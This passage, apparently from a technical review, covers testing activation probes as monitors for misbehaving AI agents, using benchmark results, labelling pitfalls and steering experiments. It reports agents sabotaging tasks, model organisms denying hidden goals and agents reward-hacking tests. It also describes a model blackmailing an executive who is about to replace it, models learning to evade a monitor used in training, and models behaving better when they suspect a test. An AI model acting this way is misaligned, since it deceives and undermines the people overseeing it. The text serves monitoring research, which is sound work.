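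They then applied the probes, without retraining, to agents in two sets of simulated environments, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. Each agent had an ordinary task. In some runs its system prompt also gave it a hidden side task, such as leaking passwords or disabling a firewall. After every tool call, the researchers appended a question about whether the agent had done anything it shouldn't, and took the difference between the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". A judge model labelled each step by whether it served the side task. The first step that did, and every later step in the run, counted as positive.

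The table shows recall on BashArena at a false positive rate of 1%. It compares the covariance probe, which uses the averages of activations from six layers and how those activations vary together, with Claude Haiku 5.5 reading the agent's actions.

| Agent | Probe AUROC | Text monitor AUROC | Probe recall | Text monitor recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.980 | 0.976 | 73% | 35% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.972 | 0.967 | 66% | 51% |
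| Kimi K3 | 0.991 | 0.967 | 92% | 48% |

On Qwen3.5, the two monitors had almost the same AUROC, but the probe caught twice as many positive steps as the other monitor. The best probe design varied between agents. On SHADE-Arena, an average of simple linear probes caught 16% of Kimi K3's positive steps, while the covariance probe caught 65%. For Nemotron-3 Ultra, the linear probes caught 46% and the covariance probe caught 29%. Results kept improving as training data was added, up to the full dataset.

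This is the best evidence so far that a probe trained on artificial conversations can detect what agents do. It also has four limitations as a guide to deployment:

- The researchers set each threshold on the test runs themselves, so the results don't show whether a threshold fixed in advance would hold.
- About 46% of the Qwen3.5 steps in the table were positive. At the base rate in the worked example, a recall of 73% and a false positive rate of 1% would give a precision of 33%.
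- The agents sabotaged because their system prompt told them to. The text monitors didn't see that prompt, while the activations may have reflected it. A probe that detected only the prompt would have raised false alarms on the steps before the sabotage began, but an agent that decides on sabotage by itself could still look different.
- The probe scored each step after the agent had acted.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested cases where the text alone doesn't determine the label. They used seven of the model organisms that Cooney and colleagues had trained to hide a goal, and added one of their own. They compared each organism's denials of its real goal with its denials of goals it didn't have. The probe's AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight organisms, far better than the probes in the earlier study. But the probe added little on these organisms beyond a much simpler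 measure, how much more probable an admission was than a denial under the model. That measure had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe.

Hollinsworth and colleagues' own model organism steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and denies doing so, but behaves normally with free users. At a 2% false positive rate, the probe flagged 94% of its denials to business customers and 2% of the same denials to free users. They suggest that in the free setting the model may not believe it has the goal of promoting Bird Labs. If so, the probe is right in both settings, but a developer who used it only in the free setting would have concluded that the model had no hidden goal.

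### Mistakes in the labels

Labellers usually skip conversations that look harmless, which can hide many positives. For *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 runs in which Qwen3 8B tried to solve programming problems, often by cheating. At first, a judge model labelled only the runs that passed the visible tests or changed the test files, and the researchers counted the rest as negative. An audit then found failed attempts to cheat among those negatives, such as runs where the agent had emptied the test file and written no solution. Labelling those groups of runs in full added 8,413 positives, so the first round had missed about a quarter of the known positives.

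That study also shows why a team has to decide in advance whether a failed attempt counts as cheating. On problems where the agent could edit the tests, monitors trained to recognise attempts detected them with AUROCs of 0.96 or higher. Monitors trained only on successful cheating scored between 0.13 and 0.65 on the same task, mostly because they had learned to classify failed attempts as honest.

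Percentage agreement between labellers is misleading when positives are rare. Suppose two people each mark 10 of 500 conversations as positive, and only 5 of these are the same. They agree on 98% of the conversations, but they would agree on about 96% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.98 − 0.9608)/(1 − 0.9608), or 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Jiang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.90 between their judge and a second model, and 0.94 between the final labels and those of a person who didn't know them. A language model helped that person read the code, so the two sets of labels may share some errors.

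Agreement between labellers can't reveal a mistake in a labelling rule that they all apply. In BashArena, nearly all the honest runs that the judge wrongly marked as sabotage concerned the firewall. The labelling rules counted removing any firewall block as weakening the firewall, even where the block had no effect on incoming traffic. Hollinsworth and colleagues had two other judge set-ups check these labels, and both reproduced at least 95% of them.

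The judge's labels also depend on how much of a run it reads. Hollinsworth and colleagues' judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, saw one step at a time. When asked the same question again, it kept at least 95% of its labels. When given the whole run and the agent's reasoning, it kept 83% on a representative set of SHADE-Arena steps and 52% on a set of hard ones. The researchers also gave 40 disputed steps from the representative set to a stronger model that had read everything. It agreed with Haiku's original label on 9 of them, and on 22 it agreed with the label Haiku gave after reading the agent's reasoning for the step.

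The researchers deliberately included many doubtful steps in these samples. After reweighting the samples to match the full data, they found that adding the reasoning changed fewer than 3% of SHADE-Arena labels and about 0.15% of BashArena labels. Small error rates still matter in a low band. A judge that wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless conversations as positive would add about 900 false positives to the low band of the worked example, so someone should reread every positive there and a random sample of the negatives.

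Judges can also refuse to answer, and they refuse more often on positive cases. When Claude Opus 5.5 monitored Qwen3.5's SHADE-Arena runs, a safety filter blocked about half of the positive steps and 5% of the negative ones. A team that drops refused conversations from its sample will underestimate the number of positives. The team needs another judge or a person to label those conversations.

### Taking the score before the act

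A probe applied after the agent has edited the tests may only be detecting the edit. If the probe is meant to track an intention, its score before the edit should predict the edit. The negatives should be moments before harmless actions, at similar points in similar runs, so that the probe can't succeed by detecting how far the run has progressed. The text-only baseline should be given all the text written up to the same moment, since agents often write down their plans.

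The probe can be read as early as the last token of the prompt. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports a test of this kind with 100 prompts about conflicting values. The researchers shuffled the labels 200 times and reran their procedure each time to see how well it scored by chance. If the real labels score higher than all 200 shuffles, the p-value is 1/201, or about 0.5%. A team with few labelled positives can test a frozen probe with less compute by keeping its scores fixed and shuffling the labels within groups of similar conversations. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) takes its readings on one set of questions and measures behaviour on another, so shared content can't produce the correlation.

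Jiang and colleagues took readings while the agent was still writing its code. Three quarters of the way through the last turn, their activation probe scored 0.949 at separating cheating from honest attempts at the same problem. A quarter of the way through, on problems where the agent couldn't edit the tests, it scored 0.716. They caution that this doesn't establish that the probe detects cheating before it happens. They measured time from the end of the turn rather than from the start of the shortcut, so the agent may already have written the cheating code when they took the readings.

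### Reruns that end differently

A language model chooses its tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce both honest and dishonest runs. Comparing runs of the same prompt rules out the possibility, present in every test so far, that the probe only detects prompts that invite misbehaviour.

The team calculates a separate AUROC for each prompt that had both outcomes, then averages over prompts, so a probe can't raise the average by distinguishing between prompts.

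Jiang and colleagues scored their monitors this way on 239 problems that had both outcomes. Their best activation probe reached 0.987, but a logistic regression on 22 simple features of the finished code and tests reached 0.985, so once the code exists, the activations add very little overall. The probe had a larger advantage on problems where the agent couldn't edit the tests (0.997 against 0.973), and the probe can run before the code is finished.

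These runs came from prompts that encouraged cheating. With a neutral prompt, the model took a shortcut in only 0.9% of 4,000 runs. At that rate, 20 reruns of a prompt would include at least one shortcut only about 17% of the time. A team working with ordinary traffic should therefore start from prompts that have already led to the behaviour.

The nearest equivalent in *Telling FIBS* uses multiple-choice questions that the model answers the same way ten times out of ten. The researchers added a hint that either matched the model's answer or pointed to a wrong one, and kept cases where the model followed it. On the larger models, the probe almost perfectly separated the two answers in each pair, one given after each kind of hint. Because the hints differed, though, the probe could have been detecting a conflict between the hint and the model's original answer.

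A score taken at the end of the prompt can't pass the rerun test, since every rerun starts from the same activations. *Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) sampled four answers to each prompt, and its prompt-only score was the same for all four. Such a score can predict how often a prompt leads to some behaviour, but not which runs will show it. The paper also used the prompt's activations to forecast the answer's average activations, then applied a probe for the behaviour to that forecast. This predicted behaviour better than a probe on the prompt itself for all four groups of behaviours tested, though some of the gains were small and people had not checked the judge's labels extensively.

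A team can combine the two tests by stopping a run partway, before anything has gone wrong, and continuing it many times from that point. Suppose the agent cheats by editing the tests in 16 of 20 continuations from one stopping point and in 2 of 20 from another. A probe for the intention to cheat should give the first stopping point a higher score. The label is then a rate rather than a yes or no, as in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), where probes use the activations from before an answer to predict how often the model will succeed.

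### Replaying production conversations

Continuing real conversations many times requires a safe way to rerun them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes one developed at OpenAI to estimate how often a new model will misbehave. The researchers took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Judge models with fixed instructions then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the same judges checked the new model's real replies. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments.

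It provides the realistic base rates needed to evaluate a probe, though it didn't score any probes. The table shows some of these rates for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies. The last column is calculated for a probe with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate.

| Behaviour | Predicted from replays | Measured after release | Precision of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presents something as fact despite reasoning that it isn't | 127.2 | 322.3 | 23% |
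| Misstates or invents tool results | 198.2 | 206.8 | 16% |
| Uses the browser as a calculator and acts as if it had searched | 1.7 | 35.2 | 3% |
| States in its reasoning that it is being tested | 2.7 | 2.2 | 0.2% |

Most of a probe's alarms for these behaviours would be false even if it worked as well on traffic as on controlled prompts. A team sampling replies at random would have to label about 284,000 of them to find 100 cases of the browser trick. Sampling by score band takes far fewer labels, provided the probe's ranking is at least roughly right.

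Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the measured rate, but the browser trick was 21 times as common as predicted. For GPT-5.4, the replays were about as accurate overall as assuming that rates had not changed since GPT-5.2, but they did better on behaviours whose rates had changed a lot. Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the replay environment and the real one. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

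Replays have an advantage over written tests for any state that depends on the model's view of its situation. When GPT-5.2 was asked to classify transcripts as real use or a test, it labeled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the runs in every group of standard evaluations. The rate for replays was close to the rate for real conversations.

Agents are harder to replay because their tools act on files and services that have since changed. The researchers had a language model simulate the tool results instead. When they gave it the original run, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past results and read-only access to services, another model could no longer tell the simulated runs from the real ones. A team testing a probe should still check replayed runs against real ones, since a simulated tool result could affect the activations even if it looks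 realistic to the model judging it.

Replay also can't reliably find very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily where failures are likely, then correcting for the uneven sampling. Sampling by score band does this by using the probe's score to choose where to sample more.

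### What privacy rules leave out

A developer can't label all of its traffic. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations only from people who allow their data to be used to improve models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from the API and the coding tool Codex, and conversations with attachments. Their main results therefore cover a filtered part of consumer chat. A probe that passed on this sample would be untested on much of the work customers give to agents. For agent data, the researchers used runs by OpenAI's own employees, who may use agents differently from customers.

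Removing names and other personal details changes the text and therefore the activations. It is safer to record the probe's score during the original conversation and remove the details only from the copy the labellers read. Storing the activations instead of the text doesn't remove the privacy risk, because tools like natural language autoencoders can turn them into descriptions of the text.

Outside researchers usually have no access to private traffic. As a substitute, Williams and colleagues replayed WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The predicted rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Outsiders can therefore use WildChat to roughly estimate a probe's false positive rate on chat, but not on current agent runs.

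### Repeating the test after an update

After an update, the old labels no longer apply, because they describe what the old version did. The team needs the new version's replies to the old prompts, which it can get before release by replaying those prompts. It can then check the frozen probe and threshold against the new version's behaviour before relying on them. Once real traffic arrives, the team should draw a fresh sample by score band.

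Recall and the false positive rate are the figures to compare before and after a model update, because precision also changes with the base rate. GPT-5.4 misstated or invented tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2. That increase alone would have raised the precision of the probe in the table above from 6% to 16%.

An update can also introduce behaviour that the labelling rules don't mention. The browser trick first appeared with GPT-5.1, so a judge with a list of older misbehaviours might have missed it. Some of the sampled conversations therefore also need to be read without a fixed list of behaviours to look for.

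Traffic changes even while the model stays the same. For a typical category of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues found more variation within one model's deployment than between successive models, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. Testing on a regular schedule would catch changes within a deployment that testing only at each release would miss.

New tools or tasks are another reason to repeat the scoring. On a different set of programming problems designed to tempt the agent, one of Jiang and colleagues' activation probes scored 0.917 and another scored 0.634, although the second had done better on the original problems.

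Retesting matters most if the developer uses the probe's scores to train the model, because the model may learn to avoid detection instead of changing its behaviour. Jiang and colleagues tried this with several monitors, penalising runs that the monitor scored as cheating. When the monitor was a TF-IDF word classifier, its AUROC on the agent's passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14 within 240 training steps. The agent still cheated, but now mostly without comments in its code. An activation probe not used in the training still flagged 96% of the shortcuts.

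With a strong penalty from an activation probe, cheating fell from 82–91% of passing solutions to 1–5%. A separate judge confirmed the drop. The probe's own scores could not have confirmed it, because they would also fall if the agent had learned to evade the probe. Most of these training runs lasted only 120 steps and the longest lasted 360, so a longer run might still produce an agent that evades the probe.

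## Changing the probed direction to see whether behaviour changes

A probe may predict an act even if it detects only a by-product of the act's cause. Suppose repeated test failures make a coding agent more likely to edit the tests and also lead it to plan a longer explanation. A probe that detects the planned explanation would score high before the edits, even among reruns of the same prompt. It would stop predicting the edits once the developer trained the model to write shorter replies.

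*Representation Without Control* (2026) calls a representation epiphenomenal if it is present in the activations but has no causal connection to the output. Ritchie and colleagues raised the same problem about brain scans. With a language model, researchers can test for this by changing the activations and recording what the model then does.

### Steering and ablation step by step

1. Choose a direction, such as the probe's weights or a difference of means, and scale it to length 1. Call it v.
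2. Choose the layers and tokens at which to intervene.
3. To steer, add a multiple of v to each activation vector h. A common form is h + a‖h‖v, where ‖h‖ is the length of h and a is the strength. To ablate, remove whatever h contains along v, which gives h − (v·h)v.
4. Run the same prompts at several strengths, positive and negative, and record the criterion behaviour. Whoever labels it shouldn't know which runs had which strength.
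5. Repeat everything with random directions of the same size.
6. Check for side effects, such as garbled text or worse answers to unrelated questions.

For example, take h = (5, 10) and v = (0.6, 0.8), so that v·h is 11. Ablation gives (−1.6, 1.2), which has no component along v. Steering with a strength of 0.1 raises v·h to about 12.1. Both interventions necessarily change the score of a probe that reads v at this layer, so only the model's behaviour counts as evidence.

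The random directions show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model at all. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with v, so adding it changes the activations as much as adding v does but barely changes their component along v.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, show why steering should be compared with a random direction. They steered three models towards "unknown" while the models answered trivia questions. On questions where Llama gave a wrong answer that it rarely repeated when asked again, steering raised the share of "I don't know" replies by 44 points, compared with 7 for a random direction, so the "unknown" direction itself had an effect. Steering also corrected 11% of the wrong answers for which Llama could sometimes produce the right one, but a random direction corrected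 6%. On Gemma, the random direction corrected more than the "unknown" direction, 9% compared with 3%. A random direction can correct answers because any push can change the model's choice when two answers were nearly tied.

Interventions of equal size can disrupt a model by different amounts, so Sadeghi and Becker matched them by their side effects instead. They measured how much each intervention changed the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences, then compared the directions' effects at strengths that produced the same change.

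The table shows what the possible results support.

| Result | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|
| Adding v raises the behaviour, subtracting it lowers it, and random directions do neither | The direction can influence the behaviour |
| Removing v from ordinary runs reduces the behaviour | The model was using information along v in those runs |
| Adding v works but removing it changes little | The direction can influence the behaviour, but the model doesn't need it there |
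| Random directions do as much as v | The effect is general disruption |
| Neither adding nor removing v does anything, though another intervention on the same state does | The probe probably reads a by-product |

Removing a direction can also have only a partial effect. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding a direction reliably changed which language a model wrote in, but removing it didn't completely erase the model's representation of the language. Other directions presumably carried some of the same information.

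### The best probe may be a poor direction to steer

The direction that best detects a state can differ from the one that best changes it, so a failure to steer doesn't always mean that the probe reads a by-product. Suppose the first number in an activation vector is s + n and the second is n, where s is the state and n is unrelated variation. Subtracting the second number from the first gives s, so the ideal probe has weights (1, −1). But a change in the state changes only the first number, while steering along (1, −1) changes both. A difference of means would give (1, 0), which steers better even though it is a worse probe. Haufe and colleagues described this distinction for brain recordings in 2014.

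Sadeghi and Becker found that probes with higher AUROCs did not steer the models better. Their best probes for truthfulness and sentiment had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. But at an equal side effect, the best truthfulness probes shifted the models towards true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did. For sentiment, the best probes and the difference of means steered about equally well.

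*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which studies how a model resolves conflicting instructions, reports a similar gap. The direction that best separated the classes barely steered the model and caused refusals and repetition. Averaging the weights of four probes gave a direction that steered it much better. A team should therefore try several directions before concluding that a probe reads a by-product.

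Sometimes every method tried fails to change behaviour as intended. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a model whose activations could be used to predict whether its answer would be correct. The author tried seven ways of choosing what to add to the activations, including three trained adapters. All seven changed the output, but none in the intended direction. The evaluations were small, but the author had first checked that the intervention affected the output and that the effect grew with the intervention's strength, which makes a technical fault less likely.

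A prompt can serve as a second check. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that outputs a marker when it recognises a test. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker, while steering vectors reduced it less. Tests with the vectors alone would have underestimated how much the state affects this model.

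### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The most detailed study to follow a set of directions from synthetic text to behaviour is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* by Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026). They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "desperate", without using the word or its synonyms. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over the stories, starting at the 50th token, and subtracted the average across all emotions.

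The resulting vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the team recorded activations on neutral dialogues, found the main directions of variation (enough to explain half the variance), and removed them from the emotion vectors. This made the scores less noisy, though the main findings also held without this step.

The team then computed the scores on a large collection of documents and chats, and each vector scored highest on passages that illustrated its emotion. When a user reported taking a dose of Tylenol, the "afraid" score rose as the dose became dangerous, although almost nothing in the wording changed. The Tylenol result matters because wording alone can explain much of the other evidence. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the story procedure with fixed word vectors, which involve no language model, and they too could identify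 the emotions on new topics.

The team trained a second kind of probe on dialogues to detect a character's emotion even when the character hid it. It picked the right one of 15 emotions in 39% to 83% of held-out cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. It transferred badly to natural documents, where its highest-scoring passages had little discernible emotional content.

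Even the vectors that transferred track whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that point, whoever it belongs to, rather than a lasting mood. In one test scenario, the "desperate" score rose sharply while the model was reading an email in which an executive begged a colleague to keep an affair secret. A monitor that averaged scores over everything the model read would count this as desperation in the model. Scores just before the reply are more informative. They had a correlation of 0.87 with scores in the reply, compared with 0.59 for scores at the end of the user's message.

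Most of the evidence comes from constructed settings, including all the steering:

| Setting | Real or constructed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents and chats | Mostly real, but not this model's own output | Scores |
| A coding session inside Anthropic | Real | Scores in one example |
| More than 6,000 evaluation scenarios | Constructed | Scores |
| Choices between 64 activities | Constructed | Scores and steering |
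| An executive to blackmail | Constructed | Scores and steering |
| Coding tasks with impossible tests | Constructed | Scores and steering |

The model chose between the activities in every pair, and the team turned its choices into ratings. An activity's "blissful" score correlated with its rating at 0.71, and its "hostile" score at −0.74. Steering towards "blissful" while the model read an activity raised its rating by an average of 212 points, and steering towards "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, an emotion's correlation with the ratings predicted its steering effect well (r = 0.85).

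For "blissful" and "hostile", scores correlated with preference about equally well across layers, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers. So a probe at a late layer could predict the model's preferences about as well as one at a middle layer, while reading activations that have little effect on those preferences.

In the blackmail scenario, the model learns that an executive who is about to replace it is having an affair. The team used an early version of the model because the final one recognised the test so often that it didn't blackmail anyone. Without steering, the early version blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.05 raised the rate to 72%, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 0%.

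The coding experiment covered seven tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. As the strength of the "desperate" vector increased from −0.1 to 0.1, the rate of reward hacking rose from about 5% to about 70%. Increasing the "calm" vector over the same range reduced the rate from about 65% to about 10%. In one task, the model had to write a function that sums a list faster than is realistic. Its usual shortcut was to check a few elements for even spacing and then apply a formula that gives wrong answers for unevenly spaced lists. The model took a shortcut in 30% of unsteered runs, in all runs with "desperate" at 0.05 and in none at −0.05.

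General disruption probably doesn't explain these results, because it would presumably push the rate the same way whether the vector was added or subtracted. The direction evidently can influence shortcuts, but steering alone doesn't establish that it represents desperation.

### An emotion or a situation

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts*, proposes that these models may represent the situation, such as an agent running out of options, and that the emotion vectors capture only the part people describe in emotional terms. If so, steering with "desperate" would work through a proxy for the situation, and a monitor built on emotions would miss dangerous situations that have no emotional counterpart.

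Peiris's argument draws on Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model's "desperate" score rose when it was stuck and fell once it found a way forward, even by cheating. In other experiments, positive emotions increased destructive actions and negative ones reduced them. Peiris argues that a single mechanism explains both results, because an agent that is stuck looks for any way out, while one with a clear path and the right tools simply acts.

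When steered towards "desperate", the model cheated in a composed tone, which the note also counts as evidence against the emotion hypothesis. This evidence is weaker, since a representation could affect a decision without affecting the wording.

Peiris proposes measuring emotion scores on episodes in which the model hid what it had done. Anthropic had analysed these episodes with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, each with its own direction. Features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active, but Anthropic's report gives no emotion scores for them. If the emotion scores were flat while the concealment features were active, the emotion directions would be failing to capture something important. A second test would check whether features related to reward hacking become active before the "desperate" score rises.

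The first test would show a developer what an emotion monitor misses, which is probably the more urgent question. But flat scores during concealment wouldn't rule out desperation as a cause of shortcuts, and the order in which two signals appear can't prove that either is a cause.

Steering with the two parts separately would be a more direct test. If e is the emotion direction and c the situation direction, both unit vectors, then e − (e·c)c is the part of the emotion direction orthogonal to c. The post *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* splits a direction in this way, into whether a machine or a human grades the work and whether the grade is for correctness or quality. If steering with the remaining emotion part no longer changed the rate of shortcuts but steering with the situation direction did, that would favour Peiris's explanation.

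### Suppressing the representation of a test

Steering has also produced some of the best evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an experiment with 100 artificial scenarios that tempt the model to do something unethical, such as deleting evidence against itself. The model said it suspected a test in over 80% of them and misbehaved in none.

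The researchers then suppressed 14 directions that might represent the idea of a test. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, such as one for fake or suspicious content. The other four came from pairs of sentences, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Suppressing any of the 14 made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing the most effective directions raised misbehaviour to 8–9%, but for most directions it stayed between 0% and 5%.

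Ten random features of the same size as the chosen ones produced no misbehaviour. This is a stronger control than vectors of random numbers would be, because the model's activations vary along the features' directions. But the control matches only the ten chosen features in size, because the researchers didn't scale the four sentence-pair vectors to that size.

These results support the claim that representations related to testing helped keep the model's measured misbehaviour at zero. They don't show that the model would misbehave 8% of the time in deployment, because the researchers tuned the steering strength to maximise the effect, the scenarios were artificial, and 8–9% is the highest of 14 results. Anthropic also can't rule out that some of the vectors combine the idea of a test with ethical behaviour, or that the steering impaired the model's reasoning. In one example, the steered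 model deleted the incriminating files without discussing the deletion, which the unsteered model rarely does when it misbehaves.

The effect also varied between datasets. Misbehaviour rose only to a few per cent on scenarios about sabotaging research, and it stayed at zero on scenarios about financial crime even where the model mentioned tests less often. So changing the direction can affect what a model says about being tested without affecting what it does. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) likewise treats representing a test, mentioning it and being influenced by it as separate measurements.

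*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* (Hua et al., 2026) tested steering on a model whose deployment behaviour was known. The model had been trained to add type hints (notes on the kind of data a variable holds) to its Python code mainly during tests. Steering made it write code in tests as it would in deployment. The steering vector came from the model before this training, so it can't simply have been a direction for type hints that the training created.

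### Effects in steered and ordinary runs

A direction that changes behaviour under steering may have little to do with ordinary behaviour. Anthropic tested this by taking ten unsteered replies from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 to each of the 100 scenarios. Among replies that didn't mention a test, scores on four of the features predicted misbehaviour better than chance, but only weakly. Steering with the features could influence the model, but their scores explained little of why it misbehaved in some runs and not in others.

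One reason for such a gap is that steering can push activations far outside their normal range. Suppose activation vectors have a length of about 100, and their component along v lies between −4 and 4 on ordinary traffic. A steering strength of 0.05 adds 5 to that component, which takes an average case past the top of the range. A strength of 0.5 adds 50, and the model's behaviour at that point is weak evidence of how it behaves at 4.

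Sofroniew and colleagues saw this happen with the "blissful" vector. At a strength of 0.3, the model described defrauding elderly people as "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, its description no longer mentioned fraud. The experiment on preferences also used 0.5, so some of the change in ratings may have come from the model losing track of what the activity was. The coding and blackmail experiments used much smaller strengths, but the effect of the "angry" vector on blackmail still peaked at about 0.025 and declined at higher strengths, because the model exposed the affair instead of using it as leverage.

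A team can avoid this by setting the component to a value that occurs on real traffic, rather than adding a fixed amount. If q is a high value of v·h, such as the 99th percentile on traffic, the new activation is

h + (q − v·h)v

Using the average for q gives a gentler form of ablation, since a component of exactly zero may itself be unusual.

### Steering in replayed conversations

Steering results from controlled prompts may not transfer to deployment either. A direction that drives shortcuts on impossible coding tasks may matter less in ordinary sessions, where an agent might edit a test because it misread the instructions. Each of the three sets of scenarios for Sonnet 4.5 gave a different result. Constructed scenarios also make models more likely to express suspicion that they are being tested. Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5.2's outputs expressed suspicion of an alignment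 test in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from such tests, but in 0.018% of production traffic. Replaying real conversations mostly avoids this suspicion.

Nobody would want to make a deployed agent more desperate to see what happens. But a developer can replay logged conversations offline, so that no user receives an altered reply and no command reaches a real system:

1. Sample logged conversations from every band of probe scores, and cut each one off before the behaviour could occur.
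2. Continue each one many times without any change, with simulated tools where needed.
3. Continue it again with the direction ablated, with the direction set to a high but natural value, and with random directions that have the same side effect.
4. Have a judge who doesn't know the condition label what the model did.

The number of continuations needed depends on how common the behaviour is. Detecting a fall from 30% to 15% takes about 120 independent continuations per condition, with the usual 80% chance of finding a real effect. Detecting a fall from 0.2% to 0.1% takes about 23,000. If the team starts from conversations in which a rare behaviour has already occurred, the behaviour will tend to occur less often on a rerun even without steering, so the team has to compare the steered continuations with the unchanged ones rather than with the original log.

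Replay can also test whether the model ordinarily uses what the probe reads. If it does, ablating the probed direction should change behaviour most in conversations where the probe's score was high. Suppose ablation cuts the rate of shortcuts from 40% to 15% in high-scoring conversations and leaves it at 4% in low-scoring ones. That would be good evidence that the score tracks something the model acts on in real use. If the rate stayed at 40% in the high-scoring conversations, the probe might still be useful as a warning, but it would probably be reading a by-product rather than a cause of the shortcuts.
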